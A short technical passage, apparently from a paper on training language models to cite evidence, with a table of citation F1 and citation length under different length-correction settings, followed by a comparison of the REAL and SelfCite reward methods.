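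| Training | Citation F1 | Average citation length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the reward | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| With length correction | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| Without length correction | 60.5 | 152.9 |

REAL trains the verifier to change its verdict when evidence is missing, whereas SelfCite looks for better citations for statements the model has already made. It chooses among ten citations without changing the statements, and the additional training barely changed the accuracy of the answers. If a verifier has already learned that a claim is true, its verdict may be almost equally likely with or without any of the cited sentences. Every citation then gets a reward close to zero, which leaves SelfCite little basis for choosing between them.
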